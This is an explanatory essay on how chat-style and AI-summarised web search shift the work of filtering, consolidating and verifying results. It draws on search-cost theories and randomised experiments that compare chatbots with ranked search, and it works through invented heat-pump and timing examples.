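# How Chat-Style Search Changes the Work of Filtering and Summarising Web Results

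## From a list of links to a written answer

A web search engine takes a query, usually a few words, and returns pages that may help. From the 1990s on, the results page held mainly a ranked list of links, each with a title, an address and a short extract called a snippet. In this kind of search, called ranked web search, the engine finds and orders the pages, and the user chooses which to read and draws an overall conclusion from them.

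Large language models, programs that generate text by predicting which words come next, have changed what a results page can contain. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and by February 2023 Microsoft and Google had both announced search tools built on such models (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023, *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*). These tools return an integrated answer, a single text that combines information from several sources. Conversational search is the form in which users can ask in ordinary language and then ask follow-up questions.

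More than a billion people were using AI Overviews, the integrated answers Google places on some results pages, by March 2025, according to Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025). AI Mode, Google's separate conversational interface, is still much smaller. It accounted for 6.8% of searches in October 2026, according to data from the web traffic firm Similarweb cited in *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews* (Goodwin, 2026). However, the average number of prompts per session had more than doubled since January.

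Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* says that AI Overviews "can take the work out of searching", but how far that is true depends on what work the search involved.

### The work in a ranked search

Some searches involve hardly any filtering or summarising. In *Ordinary Search Engine Users assessing Difficulty, Effort, and Outcome*, Singer, Norbisrath and Lewandowski (2012) gave adults in Hamburg twelve search tasks. Half were look-ups that one query and one page could settle, such as finding the birth date of the composer of *The Magic Flute*. The other six were complex. One asked participants to collect half a page on politics and living conditions in Kazakhstan, as if they were about to take a job there. Under the paper's definition, a search task is complex if it needs aggregation (finding several documents on a known aspect), discovery (coming upon a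 new aspect) or synthesis (turning the findings into a single document), and people typically repeat these activities several times.

Many household questions seem simple but are complex in this sense. One example is whether a heat pump will cost less to run than a gas boiler in a small house. A heat pump uses electricity to move warmth indoors from outside, and delivers more energy as heat than it consumes as electricity. But gas is usually cheaper than electricity per unit of energy, so the answer is not obvious.

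In ranked search, the householder begins by wording a query. Search engines have tended to handle long, complex queries badly, and Spatharioti and colleagues saw in search records that people comparing cars often looked up one model and one feature at a time. Our householder might likewise try "heat pump running cost" and later "gas price per kWh". A deeper difficulty, which information scientists have known about for decades, is that people struggle to specify a need they do not yet understand. Someone who has never heard of seasonal efficiency, for example, cannot search for it. Kaushik and Jones (2018), in *Exploring Current User Web Search Behaviours in Analysis Tasks*, trace this idea to Nicholas Belkin's model of "anomalous states of knowledge".

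The householder then scans the titles and snippets and filters the results, deciding which deserve attention. The first page may include an installer selling pumps, a forum post by a disappointed owner, an official advice page from another country and a newspaper article that predates the last change in tariffs. Nobody tells the householder to discount the installer, so they have to judge each result from clues such as the site's name and the date.

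After that the householder opens pages, reads them and extracts facts. Four numbers matter here: the price of electricity, the price of gas, the boiler's efficiency and the pump's efficiency, meaning the heat it delivers over a season for each unit of electricity. Heat from the pump costs the electricity price divided by the pump's efficiency. Heat from the boiler costs the gas price divided by the boiler's efficiency. So the pump is cheaper to run when

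electricity price ÷ gas price < pump efficiency ÷ boiler efficiency.

Suppose that electricity costs 3.5 times as much as gas and that the boiler turns 90% of its fuel into useful heat. (These figures are illustrative, not current prices.) The installer's page assumes a pump efficiency of 4, which makes the right-hand side of the formula 4.4, so the pump costs about a fifth less to run than the boiler. The forum post reports an efficiency of 2.5, which makes the right-hand side 2.8, so the pump costs about a quarter more. Consolidation, which means combining what several sources say into one conclusion, mostly involves settling that disagreement. The owner may have got 2.5 because of old radiators or a badly set-up system. The size of the house, which the householder thought was the main issue, is not in the formula and matters only through fixed charges. A home that gives up gas altogether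 stops paying the daily charge for the gas connection, which is a larger share of a small bill.

The last step is verification, which means checking a statement against a source other than the one that made it. In ranked search, people do much of this by reading several results. Someone who reads both the installer and the forum learns that one claim is contested without setting out to check anything.

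### What search engines took over before chat

Users never did all the filtering and summarising themselves. Ranking is a form of filtering, and most people leave it to the search engine. Snippets took over more of the work. An early design problem was whether to show a page's opening sentences or sentences that fit the query. *AI Overviews in Academic Search* (Schott, Silva and colleagues, 2026) summarises the experiments that settled it. Tombros and Sanderson (1998) found that query-fitted summaries improved both precision (the share of the documents people picked that were relevant) and recall (the share of the relevant documents that they picked), and that people needed to open fewer full documents to judge relevance. White and colleagues (2003) found that such summaries reduced the number of queries and the time a task took, and left users more satisfied.

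Better extracts were already reducing how much people had to read two decades before chatbots appeared on results pages. "Instant answers" went further. Spatharioti and colleagues show a Bing page from May 2023 for the query "what is the cargo space of a 2020 jeep wrangler", with a highlighted answer taken from a linked website. For a question like that, a user of ranked search could get the answer without leaving the results page.

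Snippets and instant answers did not combine pages. They are extractive, which means that the engine copies words from a single source. An integrated answer is abstractive, which means that the model writes new sentences. Schott and colleagues note that new sentences can be more coherent than copied ones but can also contain claims found in no source. In the heat-pump case, a snippet might have supplied the installer's 4 or the owner's 2.5, but the householder would still have had to compare the two.

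### How a system writes an integrated answer

The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system fetches documents and a language model writes an answer from them. Companies keep most of the engineering private, but Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, built a small system of this type for an experiment and described its parts. They collected 47 documents on each of three disputed topics, such as whether the US government should provide universal health care. When a participant asked a question, the system searched a vector database for passages close to it in meaning. Such a database stores each passage as a list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. The system then added the passages it found to the prompt (the model's input text), along with the conversation so far and instructions to base the response on those passages.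 A June 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote the reply.

Google works on the same principle at the scale of the web. Its November 2026 document *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*, quoted by Schwartz (2026) in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews*, sets out the steps. For an AI Overview, Google's systems start from the ordinary ranked results, examine them for relevance and pass snippets to the model. The model may also run related searches, which Google calls query fan-out. In its guide for website owners, Google gives the example of a user who asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, where the extra queries might include "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". The model writes its response from what these searches return, then cites and links to pages that support it. Google's systems choose which links to display by weighing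 relevance and quality against a clear layout and a diverse set of sources.

Suppose the householder now types the heat-pump question into such a system, worded as they would say it. The system breaks it into searches, perhaps one on pump efficiency and another on current tariffs. Its retrieval and ranking steps scan and filter the results. The model then extracts the figures, does the division and writes a paragraph with a verdict and some links. The householder no longer has to open a page, but still has to supply details the system doesn't have, such as the age of the radiators, and judge whether the answer fits the house.

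Consolidation is the largest task that moves from the reader to the model, and the hardest to check afterwards. If the model finds efficiencies of 2.5 and 4 and averages them to 3.25, the pump comes out about 3% ahead, and a reader who sees only the verdict will not learn that the sources supported opposite conclusions. A careful answer states the range and the assumption behind it. If these are missing, the householder can ask for them, but only if they think to.

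Verification also becomes a separate task, which the user can skip, because it no longer happens as a by-product of reading several pages. Google leaves this task to the user, advising on its help page for AI Mode, "Always check important info in more than one place." Users who do this by clicking the links under the answer start from a list that the system has already filtered, and the linked pages may not support the answer. *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries* (Petrova, 2026) reports an analysis in which one in nine claims in AI Overviews was not supported by the cited sources.

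A chatbot answering from memory, by contrast, fetches no web pages. Its answer comes from the model's parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining grounding*, calls what they hold "the statistical residue of training". What the model learned about the physics of heat pumps stays accurate, but tariffs keep changing after training ends, and the householder has no page to open to check how old the figure is.

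It can be hard for a reader to tell whether an answer came from retrieved pages or from the model's memory. Sharma and colleagues ran one version of their system that retrieved passages but showed no references, so missing links do not prove that an answer came from memory. Retrieval also does not stop a model from using its memory. PPC Land's description of AI Mode as writing from retrieved material "rather than from parametric memory alone" implies that it uses both.

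### Three changes that arrive together

People who compare chat with search are usually comparing three changes at once. The user can write in ordinary language instead of keywords, the system returns a synthesised answer instead of a list of links, and the user can ask follow-up questions that the system interprets in light of earlier ones. These changes can occur separately. A search engine could accept whole sentences and return only links, or accept keywords and return a summary.

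Ordinary-language queries, synthesis and dialogue also save different work and carry different risks. Ordinary language makes a query easier to write, but the user's slant can affect the answer. Google warns in its 2025 explainer that AI Mode may respond differently to "Why is an iguana a good pet?" and "Why isn't an iguana a good pet?". Synthesis saves users from reading and combining as many results themselves. Dialogue saves them from rewording their questions. After asking for a comparison of cats and dogs, a user can ask "Which one lives longer?" and the system will understand that the question is about the same animals. But Google says the system can also apply earlier context to a question that the user meant as a fresh start.

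The designs of three experiments affect how their results should be read. Sharma and colleagues gave every group the same documents, which rules out better material as an explanation for the chat users' results. But their chat systems differed from the link list in wording, synthesis and dialogue all at once. The link list was also a rather weak baseline, because its previews showed the first 200 characters of each article, close to the kind of generic extract that Tombros and Sanderson had improved on in 1998.

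Spatharioti and colleagues deliberately removed dialogue from their study. Their participants chose between pairs of sport utility vehicles by the ratio of cargo space to length, using either a list of links from Bing or a tool built on GPT-3.5 that could not refer back to earlier questions. The two still differed in wording and synthesis, but also in arithmetic, which has little to do with search. The GPT-3.5 tool had hidden instructions to do maths, so its users could ask which car had the higher ratio, while people with the list of links had to find four measurements and divide. Any time saved with the tool therefore includes time saved on arithmetic.

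Schott and colleagues came closest to changing only one variable. They added a summary of the top five results, written by GPT-4o mini, above the results list of an academic search engine for the social sciences, and left the keyword search and the list unchanged. This isolates the effect of synthesis fairly well, but only for specialised users. A social scientist looking for datasets wants the sources themselves, and a summary cannot replace those as it can replace a web page about boilers.

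### The products in late 2026

AI Overviews are the form most people see, because they appear without users asking for them. According to Google's *AI features and your website*, they appear only when Google's systems determine that they add something to the ordinary results, and they "often don't trigger". Users cannot switch them off, but after a search they can select Google's "Web" filter to show only text links.

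AI Mode has its own tab and makes the integrated answer the main content. It divides a question into subtopics and searches for them all at the same time. Google states that it sometimes returns only links, when confidence in a generated response is too low. The model behind it changes often. Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Search gets major upgrade with Gemini 4 Hydrogen* that Google launched Gemini 4 Hydrogen in AI Mode worldwide on 12 November 2026. These changes are one reason to treat an experiment on a 2023 model as evidence of how people behave with such a tool, not of how good the tools are now.

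Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode have become less separate. In January 2026, PPC Land reported, Google let users ask follow-up questions directly from an AI Overview. By the end of August, some Overviews on desktop opened fully expanded, with a text box that leads into AI Mode (Android Authority, *Google finds another way to push Search users to AI Mode*, 2026). A user may therefore begin with a ranked search and end in a conversation without having chosen to. Google has also changed how its answers show their sources. Budaraju announced the first changes in May in *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search* (2026), and in October promised clearer links and more context about sources in *More ways to connect with the web from Search* (2026). Both sets of changes matter for verification, which Google leaves to the user.

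ChatGPT, a general chatbot with web search, can answer from memory or look things up. When it looks things up, it too runs several background searches for one question. Ray (2026), in *What We Can Learn From Evolving ChatGPT Fan-Out Queries*, observed that it now limits some of those searches to particular websites, and thinks this is meant to keep out spam. If Ray is right, much of the filtering for credibility happens before any results come back. OpenAI has also been testing lists of web-only results inside ChatGPT, as Schwartz (2026) reported in November in *OpenAI Testing Web Results, See More & Other Search Results Formats*. With Google also adding conversation to its search results, "chat" and "search" are becoming less useful as names for separate products.

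Research agents do the most work on the user's behalf. They plan a series of searches, read what they find, search again and write a long report with references. When OpenAI launched its deep research feature in February 2025, it said each report would take 5 to 30 minutes. Google said that May that Deep Search could run hundreds of searches for a single question, far more than a householder would run about a boiler. But a report of many pages leaves the user with more to read than a short answer does, and with far more statements to check.

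### Ways of measuring effort

Whether chat-style search saves effort depends partly on how a researcher measures effort. Time is the obvious measure and is easy to understand, but it doesn't reflect intensity, so ten minutes of close reading counts the same as ten minutes of dismissing pop-ups. It can also count waiting as effort, since a research agent may take twenty minutes while the user does something else.

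Queries and clicks are easy to record and can help indicate how difficult a search is. Singer and colleagues cite a study by Gwizdka and Spence of 27 psychology students, in which the number of pages visited and the use of the back button helped to predict how complex people found a task. But counts can mislead badly in individual cases. Kaushik and Jones watched people carry out 32 search tasks on Google, and in two of them the participant entered one query, opened one document and then studied it, for 22 minutes on average. Judged by counts alone, those two tasks would seem to have taken little effort. A search with no clicks is even harder to interpret. Perhaps nothing relevant came up, perhaps the user failed to recognise what did, or perhaps a snippet was enough. If the search returned an integrated answer, the user may also have simply believed it. And one long question to a chatbot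 may replace five short queries, so a fall in the number of queries need not mean less thought.

Asking people for estimates instead has limits. Singer and colleagues asked participants before each task whether it would be easy, whether it would take under five minutes and fewer than five queries, and whether they would find the correct information, then asked again afterwards. People judged simple tasks more reliably than complex ones, where conversational search is most promising.

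Mental workload is the mental effort a task demands of a person. The standard questionnaire for it is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed in the 1980s. After a task, people rate six things from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. On the performance scale, 0 means perfect success and 100 means failure, so a high number is always bad. In the original procedure, people also judge which scales matter more for the task, and those judgements set the weights. Many researchers skip the weighting and use the plain average, called the raw score. If the householder rates the ranked search at 70, 10, 40, 35, 60 and 55, its raw score is 45. If the conversational search gets 40, 10, 25, 20, 30 and 25, its raw score is 25, and the newer tool appears to have removed 20 points of workload.

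The performance rating is a weakness of this measure. The householder gave it 20 because the answer seemed good. If the answer was wrong and they had known, they might have put 80, which would have raised the score to 35 and halved the apparent saving. A confident but wrong answer therefore registers as low workload. Skipping a check also lowers the workload score, along with time and clicks.

A single score also doesn't separate useful effort from wasted effort, so researchers turn to cognitive load theory, which the educational psychologist John Sweller began to develop in the 1980s. The theory starts from the fact that people can hold only a few new items in mind at once. Intrinsic load comes from the subject itself. The householder, for example, has to consider prices and efficiencies together because they interact. Extraneous load comes from the presentation, as when one page gives costs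 per year and another per kilowatt-hour. Germane load is the effort of building an understanding that lasts. A tool that cut extraneous load would make the task easier with little loss. Cutting germane load would also make the task feel easier, but it would leave the householder less able to judge the next quote from an installer. In practice the three are hard to measure separately, and Sweller later stopped treating germane load as a separate source of load. He came to regard it as the mental capacity that a person devotes to intrinsic load.

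Psychologists use the term cognitive offloading for using an outside tool to do part of a mental task, which is often sensible. Spatharioti and colleagues built a notepad into their experiment so that participants in both groups could offload remembering measurements. With an integrated answer, people can also offload the judgement about which source to believe. A finding that people "offload" more with chat therefore does not yet show which mental tasks they have stopped doing.

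Other methods measure load without asking the user. In a dual-task study, people search while also doing a small second task, and slower or poorer work on the second task suggests that the search is using up attention. Jacek Gwizdka measured load this way with 48 participants. Singer and colleagues report that these participants tended to underestimate how difficult their search tasks were. But the second task adds its own load and may change how people search. Measuring bodily signals interrupts the search less. Pupils widen with mental effort, eye-trackers record where and how long people look, and electrodes on the scalp pick up electrical activity that shifts with load. These signals can track effort from moment to moment, unlike a questionnaire at the end. But pupils also respond to screen brightness, and a long look at a paragraph may mean confusion or interest.

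## What theories of search cost predict

Researchers developed theories of search cost decades before chatbots appeared on results pages. These theories treat searching as work, in which people spend time and attention to get information they value and tend to prefer the method that takes less effort. They give reasons to expect that integrated answers will save a lot of effort on some searches and none on others.

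### Foraging for information

Pirolli and Card (1999), in *Information foraging*, borrowed their model from biology. An animal feeding on scattered bushes has to decide which bushes to visit and when to leave one for the next. Pirolli and Card proposed that people face the same problem with clusters of information, which they call patches, and that people adapt their behaviour to gain valuable information as fast as they can. In the terms of UC San Diego's *Finding Information*, a set of course notes on the theory, people try to maximise

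rate of gain = value found ÷ (time between patches + time within patches).

On the web, a patch might be a page. People spend the time between pages wording queries and scanning results, and the time within them reading. Most pages yield less and less the longer someone reads. The best moment to leave is when the next minute of reading would yield less than the average minute of the whole search. People should therefore leave each page sooner when other pages become easier to reach.

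The theory also covers which sources to skip. In an invented example, an official advice page on heat pumps takes two minutes to read and yields two useful facts, while a forum post takes two minutes and yields one. If each official page takes a minute to find, reading only official pages yields two facts every three minutes. Even a forum post already on the screen yields only one fact every two minutes, so the householder should ignore forum posts, however many there are. If each official page takes three minutes to find, the rate drops to two facts every five minutes, and the forum posts become worth reading.

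*The Cost Structure of Sensemaking* (Russell, Stefik and colleagues, 1993) had already concluded from foraging models that people should become choosier when all sources become easier to get. A choosier householder may therefore skip the forum post, which holds the figure that contradicts the installer.

Before opening a page, people estimate its value from cues such as its title or snippet. Pirolli and Card call this information scent. Schott and colleagues suggest that an AI summary of search results acts as a "scent concentrator", gathering cues from several results into one paragraph so that starting on them takes less effort. They offered this as an interpretation of their findings and did not test it separately, and their participants rarely expanded the summary beyond its first four lines. The scent can also be wrong, as some of the ten GPT-4o mini summaries they rated left out one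 or more of the five results.

An integrated answer improves the scent and also puts material from several patches in one place, so users spend almost no time moving between them and learn a great deal in the first minute of reading. After that, opening a link has to offer more per minute than asking another question would. Foraging theory therefore predicts that many people will stop at the answer, including people who are not lazy or careless. Checking looks especially unattractive because confirming a claim adds no new fact and only protects against an error that the user has no particular reason to suspect.

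### Queries against reading

Leif Azzopardi, a computer scientist then at the University of Glasgow, started instead from production theory, the part of microeconomics that describes how firms turn inputs such as labour and capital into goods. The university's *Input/output* (2011) explains that he applied it to searching, where the inputs are the effort of submitting queries and of assessing documents. A searcher can trade one for the other, either submitting many queries and glancing at a few results each time or submitting few queries and going further down each list.

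In a simple form of the model, the time a search takes is

queries × (time per query + results per query × time per result).

The value found is queries^a × (results per query)^b. Both exponents are below 1, so each extra query or result adds less than the one before. If a is larger than b, the cheapest way to reach any given value is to assess

results per query = b ÷ (a − b) × time per query ÷ time per result.

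The values a = 0.6 and b = 0.3 are invented to make the first fraction equal 1. If a query takes 15 seconds and a result takes 3 seconds to assess, the searcher should look at 5 results before trying another query. If the query takes 30 seconds, they should look at 10. Slower queries should make people search less often and read further down the results, while slower assessment should make them change queries sooner.

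*Modelling interaction with economic models of search* (Azzopardi, 2014) made the model more realistic and derived eight hypotheses about behaviour from it. The paper compared these hypotheses with what 36 people did in a laboratory study.

In conversational search, a full question takes longer to write than two keywords, which should lead people to ask less often and read more of each reply. A follow-up takes less effort because the user need not restate the subject, and that should lead to more turns. The search-cost model leaves out the effort of deciding whether to trust an answer. It assumes that searchers assess documents for relevance, whereas someone reading an integrated answer mainly has to assess whether its statements are true.

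### The cost of making sense of what you find

Finding documents may be a small part of the job. Russell and colleagues studied a team at Xerox that set out in 1989 to design a general course on laser printers for technicians. The team had to cover 21 printers, each with 10 to 20 documents of 30 to 300 pages. They first needed a common form for describing a printer, and went through four versions as they found facts that did not fit. Three groups then spent five months pulling facts from the documents and entering them into the form. A program grouped similar entries to find the concepts the course should teach.

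Russell and colleagues call this kind of work sensemaking, and break its cost into parts:

total cost = finding a form for the information + finding the data + filling in the form + doing the task itself.

Extracting and entering the data took more than 75% of the project's time. A better search engine could have shortened only the part of that time spent locating documents, which explains the paper's warning that "speeding retrieval by itself may help very little". In a longer draft, Russell and Stefik (1993) wrote, "The main problem of information isn't retrieving it, but making sense of it."

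This is probably the best theoretical reason to expect more from integrated answers than from another improvement in ranking. If locating documents takes a fifth of the time, a perfect ranking saves at most a fifth. A model that also extracts the facts and puts them into a common form does the work that takes up more of the time. In another case, a person filled in a table of laptops from magazines and product sheets, and Russell and colleagues imagined software that would find each missing figure and format it correctly. Conversational search can now do this for anyone comparing laptops. However, their cases were mostly long projects, and the shares of time may differ for a ten-minute search at home.

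They also found that people may spend the time they save on doing the job better. Once software did the grouping, the Xerox designers could compare printers on two to three times as many properties as before. A tool for ordering topics let them try about ten times as many sequences as in earlier courses. If a chatbot saves the householder five minutes and the householder spends them asking about solar panels, total search time won't fall, but the householder will still have gained something.

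### When dialogue should help

Radlinski and Craswell (2017), in *A Theoretical Framework for Conversational Search*, drew on studies of human conversation to propose a small set of properties that make a search system conversational. The system should help users express or even discover what they need, and should make clear what it can and cannot do. Both the user and the system should be able to take the lead. The system should also remember what the user said earlier and be able to evaluate items as a set as well as individually.

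These properties matter most when the searcher's need is vague or has several parts. *Understanding How Psychological Distance Influences User Preferences in Conversational versus Web Search* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a travel plan that includes accommodation, food and attractions. A good hotel may be a poor choice if it is far from everything else on the plan, and a ranked list of hotels cannot reflect that.

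But dialogue also takes time. Suppose that a clarifying question takes 10 seconds to read and answer, and that without it there is a 40% chance that the system misunderstands. After a misunderstanding, the user must spend 25 seconds writing a new prompt and 60 seconds reading another answer, so the question saves 34 seconds on average, more than the 10 it takes. If the user wants a composer's birth date and the chance of a misunderstanding is 5%, the question saves only about 4 seconds, less than it takes. Radlinski and Craswell argue that a system with the properties they describe is feasible, but they do not measure how much effort it would save.

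### A comparison with invented numbers

The simple comparison below combines the theories. All its figures are invented, and real ones would vary with the person, the task and the product. It assumes a question that needs several sources, which is reasonable for complex searches because one query and one document were rarely enough in Kaushik and Jones's study.

| Work | Ranked search | Integrated answer |
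|---|---|---|
| Asking | 3 queries at 15 s = 45 s | 2 prompts at 25 s = 50 s |
| Scanning | 20 snippets at 3 s = 60 s | 0 s |
| Reading | 4 pages at 60 s = 240 s | 60 s |
| Consolidation | 90 s | 0 s |
| Total before any checks | 435 s | 110 s |

The answer saves 325 seconds, or about three quarters of the time. If checking a claim against a source takes 65 seconds, the two methods take equally long when the user checks five claims (110 + 5 × 65 = 435). The householder's verdict on heat pumps depends on four numbers, so the answer would still save 65 seconds if the householder checked them all.

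The break-even point depends on how long each check takes. A link that opens at the exact sentence might cut a check to 30 seconds, and the user could then check ten claims and still save time. Other claims take longer to check. A householder can confirm an electricity tariff on one page, but sources disagree about how efficient a heat pump is in a real house. Checking that claim properly would mean finding accounts from both installers and disappointed owners, which is much of the work of a ranked search.

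The table leaves out the effects of mistakes. Suppose that 5% of claims in the answer are wrong, compared with 2% of the conclusions people reach through ranked search, and that checking a claim also lowers its risk of error to 2%. A 65-second check then reduces the risk by 3 percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if an error would cause the user more than about 36 minutes of lost time or equivalent trouble (65 ÷ 0.03 = 2,167 seconds).

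Someone who relies on four claims is better off using the chat answer whatever the stakes, because checking all four takes less than the 325 seconds saved. With six claims, the better choice depends on how much time an error would waste. If an error would waste ten minutes, leaving all six unchecked adds an expected 108 seconds, and the chat answer is still much faster. If an error would waste more than about half an hour, ranked search is faster, because checking six claims takes 390 seconds and leaving them unchecked adds an expected delay of at least 325 seconds.

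The two error rates matter more than anything in the table. If the answer is as accurate as the user's own reading, checking it is never worthwhile by this calculation, and the user keeps the full saving. If the answer is more accurate, ranked search is the riskier choice. A break-even point calculated for a 2023 chatbot therefore does not apply to a 2026 one.

The calculation also assumes that users know how often the answer is wrong and which of its claims matter. Someone who has read only the conclusion about heat pumps may not realise that it depends mainly on the pump's efficiency, and may spend the 65 seconds checking the price of gas instead.

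### Predictions that experiments can test

Chat-style search should save more time on questions that require more sources. In the table, consolidation takes 30 seconds for each page after the first. At that rate, a question that needs eight pages takes 795 seconds by ranked search. If the chat answer still takes 110 seconds, the user can check up to ten claims and still save time. The saving therefore depends on the number of sources relative to the number of claims. A single recommendation that draws on twenty reviews is quick to check against a few of them, while a research agent's report with 60 claims would take over an hour to check in full.

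Chat-style search should save almost no time on single facts. Typing a query and reading three snippets takes 24 seconds at the table's rates, and typing a question and reading a one-line reply may take just as long. Checking the reply once would more than double that time. People who already know which website they want, such as their bank's, should save no time, since all they need is the link.

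When a reader has to check every claim, a summary can add work instead of saving it. One participant in the experiment by Schott and colleagues preferred the interface without summaries and would not trust the overview "without checking it myself so it feels redundant". For that person, the summary was extra reading. The same may be true for journalists or lawyers who are responsible for the accuracy of each statement.

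Yang and colleagues add a prediction that is not in the cost models. They expected people to find conversational search easier, relative to web search, when a task feels distant. Their reasoning was that someone planning a trip for next year wants an overview, such as which cities to visit, while someone leaving next week wants details, such as train times. In their experiment with 128 participants, those with more distant tasks preferred the conversational tool more strongly. However, everyone used web search first, so participants had already read about the trip when they tried the chatbot, which gave it an advantage.

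### Effort that may be worth keeping

All of these calculations treat filtering and consolidation as costs. Shah and Bender (2022), in *Situating Search*, argue that this is a mistake. They wrote before ChatGPT existed, and UW News' *Preserving context and user intent in the future of web search* (2022) describes the paper as a response to proposals, mainly from Google, to rebuild web search around conversational agents. Laid out in steps, their argument runs roughly as follows:

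1. People search to learn and investigate as well as to look things up.
2. They often cannot say at the start what they need, and work it out from what they find.
3. Seeing a range of sources, and who is behind each one, helps them do this and teaches them to judge sources.
4. A single synthesised answer hides the range.
5. An answer that replaces the list therefore removes part of how people come to understand a subject.

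People search for different reasons. Shah and Bender contrast asking how tall Mount Fuji is with asking how to prepare for climbing it after hiking another mountain. They accept that a conversational agent seems to serve simple look-ups well, except where a confident wrong answer could do harm, as with a question about mixing alcohol and painkillers. Their view of simple look-ups is consistent with the cost models, although those models also predict that look-ups offer the least effort to save.

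Shah and Bender argue that people discover their needs as they search. They describe someone in the United States who wants the number of a 24-hour advice nurse and does not know that the right number depends on their hospital or insurer. A librarian would ask which one they use. A results page shows the names of the organisations, so the user might at least notice that the number varies. Shah and Bender thought an agent would need "science-fiction level advances" to stand in for the librarian. Current chatbots can ask which insurer the user has, so the example now illustrates the problem with a careless answer more than a problem with conversational search itself.

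Their case for seeing a range of sources is stronger. Someone who asks for help to avoid eviction may find government offices, religious and secular charities, and predatory companies. Reading through them shows the person what kinds of help exist, which is useful if the first office turns them away. The Xerox study also supports this view, because finding facts that did not fit helped the team improve its description of printers. So does a model by the information scientist Pertti Vakkari, which Kaushik and Jones used in their study. In this model, people with only a vague idea of a subject look at many sources and reorganise what they know, and later read fewer sources more selectively. If the model is right, beginners have the most to gain from browsing.

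Beginners are also the most likely to mistake the predatory company for a charity. Shah and Bender concede that existing results pages, which put misinformation beside credible sources, do not help enough. A list lets people learn to judge sources, but some will just click on the top result.

Whether an answer hides the range depends on how a company designs it. An answer to the eviction question could group the organisations by type and warn about the predatory ones, which a plain list does not do. Shah and Bender were criticising systems that did not guarantee a link between the text and its citation. Some of their technical claims, such as that language models cannot reason, have not held up. They also worry that a direct answer seems final. Their example is from 2021, when Google answered a question about the ugliest language in India with Kannada, which has about 40 million speakers.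 The answer was a text snippet on an ordinary results page, so the problem existed before chat-style search.

*Stop calling poor search rankings necessary friction for learning* (Tay, 2026) is the most direct reply to the idea that effort is valuable. Tay, a librarian, answers colleagues who defend badly ranked results on the grounds that students learn from struggling with them. If bad ranking itself taught people anything, Tay argues, we should be willing to shuffle the results on purpose, which nobody wants. Some irrelevant results are informative, such as a paper from a neighbouring field that shows a student where the topic ends, but those that appear only because a word has two meanings teach almost nothing about the subject.

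Tay would keep the informative kind by design. When libraries moved books into remote storage, readers complained that they could no longer come across useful books on nearby shelves. The neighbouring books were not random, because librarians had shelved related works together. Libraries could recreate the effect with virtual shelves. Similarly, the research tool Undermind has a feature for papers that cite a topic's main works but fall outside the topic itself.

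Tay's reply refutes the claim that all search effort is worth keeping, but it does not settle the argument about integrated answers, because Tay discusses only ranking and explicitly sets aside systems that write an answer. In the table, the reply applies to much of the 60 seconds spent scanning snippets, but not to the 90 seconds spent on consolidation. Tay also grants in a footnote that students learn by rewording queries, comparing documents and integrating sources, and that a search that runs too smoothly may give them fewer chances to do so. Tay suggests adding prompts that make students compare, which would restore some of the effort that an integrated answer saves.

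The time comparison can account for learning by including the time that people will save when they reuse what they read. Suppose that reading four pages about heat pumps would save the householder ten minutes if another installer calls, and that the chance of another call is even. The expected saving is then 300 seconds, which cancels nearly all of the 325 seconds that the answer saved. Someone who wants a bus time for a single trip won't reuse what they read, so they lose nothing by taking the answer.

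## Randomised experiments on time, queries and correct answers

In a randomised experiment, researchers assign people to tools by chance, so differences in speed or accuracy are unlikely to reflect who prefers chatbots. Since 2023, several teams have used this method to compare chat-style search with conventional search. Most found that people finished sooner with the chat tool, but in an October 2026 study they took longer. Accuracy depended on the task and, above all, on whether the model's first reply was correct.

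### Time and queries

The car experiment dates from spring 2023. Its figures did not change in the final version of the paper, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*. The researchers recruited 90 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and asked them to imagine running a delivery service in a city. In each of five rounds, participants compared the cargo space and length of two cars, using either Bing's links or the GPT-3.5 tool. They had to search between one and ten times per round.

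A round took an average of 3.4 minutes with links and 1.6 minutes with the GPT-3.5 tool, about half as long. The number of queries fell by less, from 2.5 to 1.9. Many link users found a page that listed several measurements, so they did not need a separate query for each one.

Queries changed more in complexity than in number. The researchers scored each one out of 5 by counting the cars, measurements and calculations it mentioned. "Jeep Wrangler length" would score 2, while a question asking which of two cars has the higher ratio of cargo space to length would score 5. The average was 1.8 with links and 3.4 with the GPT-3.5 tool. Over the five rounds, scores rose with the GPT-3.5 tool and fell with links, so people seem to have learned quickly that they could give the chatbot the whole problem at once.

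The tool, which did not support dialogue, also did the arithmetic, so not all of the 1.8 minutes saved came from consolidation. If writing down four numbers and dividing them took 40 seconds, which is a guess, everything else saved only 68 of the 108 seconds. GPT-3.5 also relied on memory, without fetching any pages, so it had no sources to combine when it answered.

In *ChatGPT vs. Google*, Xu, Feng and Chen (2023) let participants hold a dialogue with the chatbot and gave them three different tasks. They built imitations of the two products, one using GPT-3.5 and the other using Google's search results, and analysed data from 95 people who each did all three tasks with one of them. Participants had to name the first woman in space and her age when she flew, list five websites for booking a flight from Phoenix to Cincinnati, and check three statements from a news article about the 2009 climate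 summit in Copenhagen. Participants timed themselves, and the three tasks together took 11.4 minutes with the chatbot, 39% less than the 18.8 minutes with search.

The cost models predicted that chat would save almost no time on single facts. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, it saved 46% of the time on the astronaut question, a larger share than on the flight websites (33%) or the fact-check (40%). Chat saved the most minutes on the fact-check, 4.7 compared with 1.5 on the astronaut question. The prediction assumed that searchers could read the answer in a snippet, but the astronaut question required two facts. Both were in the top result, on a page that mentioned several people, so participants had to read through it. An instant answer above the links might have removed much of the difference.

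Server logs from the same experiment suggest an even larger time saving, with 5.8 minutes for the chatbot and 15.0 for search. But the logged time ended at the chatbot's last reply or the user's last click or query, so it left out any reading afterwards. Someone who asked the chatbot one question and then studied the reply for two minutes would have a logged time of a few seconds. The participants' own timings include reading and writing down the answer, so they are probably the better measure.

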